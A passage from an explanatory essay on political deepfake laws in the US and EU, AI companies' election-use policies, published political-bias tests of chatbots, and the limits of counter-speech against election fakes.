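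In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down. He agreed that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law punished fakes that might harm a candidate while allowing fakes that helped one, and California hadn't shown that fact-checking and other counter-speech would fail. The required disclaimer would have filled the whole screen in many videos, and he wrote that requiring one on satire "would kill the joke." He suggested that the state could instead target lies about voting procedures, or allow only candidates who had actually been harmed to sue.

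Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which would have made large platforms block deceptive content about candidates. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that he found it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California has appealed. Such a law can also lead platforms to remove anything doubtful if they risk a lawsuit for leaving a fake up but not for removing a genuine video or a joke.

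Hawaii's law deterred speech before the state had punished anyone under it. O'Brien, a plaintiff in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026), wanted to post AI-made pictures of the governor holding signs with slogans such as "Satire and parody require labels," but held back for fear of prosecution. The judge found her fear reasonable and struck the law down in January 2026.

Even disclaimer laws can fail in court. In September 2026 a federal judge found that Montana's deepfake law, which required disclaimers only on negative ads, was probably unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The case concerned campaign material in which three candidates appeared to hold pride flags.

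Minnesota makes it a crime to knowingly share a deepfake in order to harm a candidate or influence an election. The ban has survived so far, but for procedural reasons. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an appeals court refused to suspend it for state representative Mary Franson because she had waited 16 months to ask. The social network X also sued, but a judge rejected its Section 230 argument, then found that X hadn't shown that the law could harm it. Neither ruling settled whether the ban violates the First Amendment.

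### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act requires disclosure instead of banning political deepfakes. Since 2 August 2026, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake has had to disclose that it is artificial. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. Satirists have to disclose deepfakes too, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, which avoids much of the problem with California's disclaimer.

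AI companies must also mark their systems' output so that software can detect it. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, so it is too early to judge how well the marks work. Breaking these rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

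The EU's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. It requires platforms to explain their moderation and handle complaints from users whose posts they remove, and the largest must also assess risks to elections. Since October 2025, another EU law has required political ads to carry a label so that voters know who paid for them. Google and Meta responded by refusing political ads in the EU, which made it harder for small parties to reach voters.

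The United States would struggle to copy the Digital Services Act because the Supreme Court, in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as the platform's own expression. American platforms can still set their own rules, and most large ones require political advertisers to disclose AI content, according to Wiley's guide.

### What AI companies forbid

Companies can also restrict what people do with their models. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies prohibited political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. Anthropic had similar bans on campaigning and lobbying until September 2025, when it narrowed them to deceptive uses and voter targeting.

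There is little public evidence of how well these rules work. They didn't stop campaigns from using language models to text voters in 2026, and they don't bind someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer.

A ban on using chatbots for campaigning can also widen the gap between rich and poor speakers. A landlords' association can hire people to write its leaflets, while a tenants' group with no money may depend on a chatbot. Anthropic's narrower rule against deceptive campaigning is better in this respect, but it requires the company to decide what counts as deceptive.

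Published tests of whether AI models are politically even-handed restrict nobody's speech. Anthropic's test compares how helpful a model is with requests from opposite political sides. In October 2025 OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. It checks, among other things, whether ChatGPT offers its own political opinions, covers only one side or refuses to answer without good reason. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers to users showed signs of political bias.

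OpenAI wrote this test and chose the standard, so the low figure is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be. A result also applies only to the version tested, and an owner can change a chatbot's politics overnight, as Musk's company did with Grok. Outside researchers could ask the public chatbots the same questions every week and report any sudden change.

### Is counter-speech still enough?

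Brandeis's remedy depends on having time to reply. California's expert told the court that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter and are hard to dislodge from people's minds. Dawood prefers disclosure and counter-speech to bans on deepfakes, but concedes that counter-speech often fails because many people hear only their own side. AI makes counter-speech harder still when it persuades people in private conversations.

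Mendez was more impressed by evidence that Grok and Community Notes, which X users add to misleading posts, are already checking claims on a large scale. But this evidence doesn't show that the checks reach the people who saw the fake, or that they arrive before the election. AI can at least help with speed, since chatbots in experiments have weakened conspiracy beliefs in a few minutes.

Suppose a fake recording of the head of the tenants' group changes 1,000 votes, and a correction wins back half of the voters it reaches. A week before the election, the correction might reach 60% of them and recover 300 votes, but on the last day it might reach 10% and recover only 50. Counter-speech clearly works badly that late, but a ban would help only if it deterred the forger or a court acted within hours. Oregon's officials took more than seven weeks just to investigate. A foreign forger has little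 reason to fear an American fine, but the threat of one could deter a local satirist, who is easy to identify.

Governments can also abuse new limits on speech. Police in Mexico have detained journalists under a law against AI fakes. In the United States, politicians write the laws on deepfakes of politicians. California's law protected candidates from fakes that harmed them, but it did not protect voters from fakes that made a candidate look good. In *Moody*, Justice Elena Kagan called the private marketplace of ideas imperfect but considered it worse to let the government decide when speech is imbalanced.

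The case for new limits is strongest where officials don't have to judge a political argument. They can determine whether a message gives the wrong election day, whether a caller is imitating someone's voice without permission, or whether a chatbot has a secret sponsor. A general ban on deceptive deepfakes would need much better evidence, since no deepfake is known to have decided an election. It would also require harder judgements. An official ruling on the advert about Talarico's welcome mat would have to decide whether leaving out the lock was deception or ordinary campaigning, and the Texas attorney general was Talarico's opponent.
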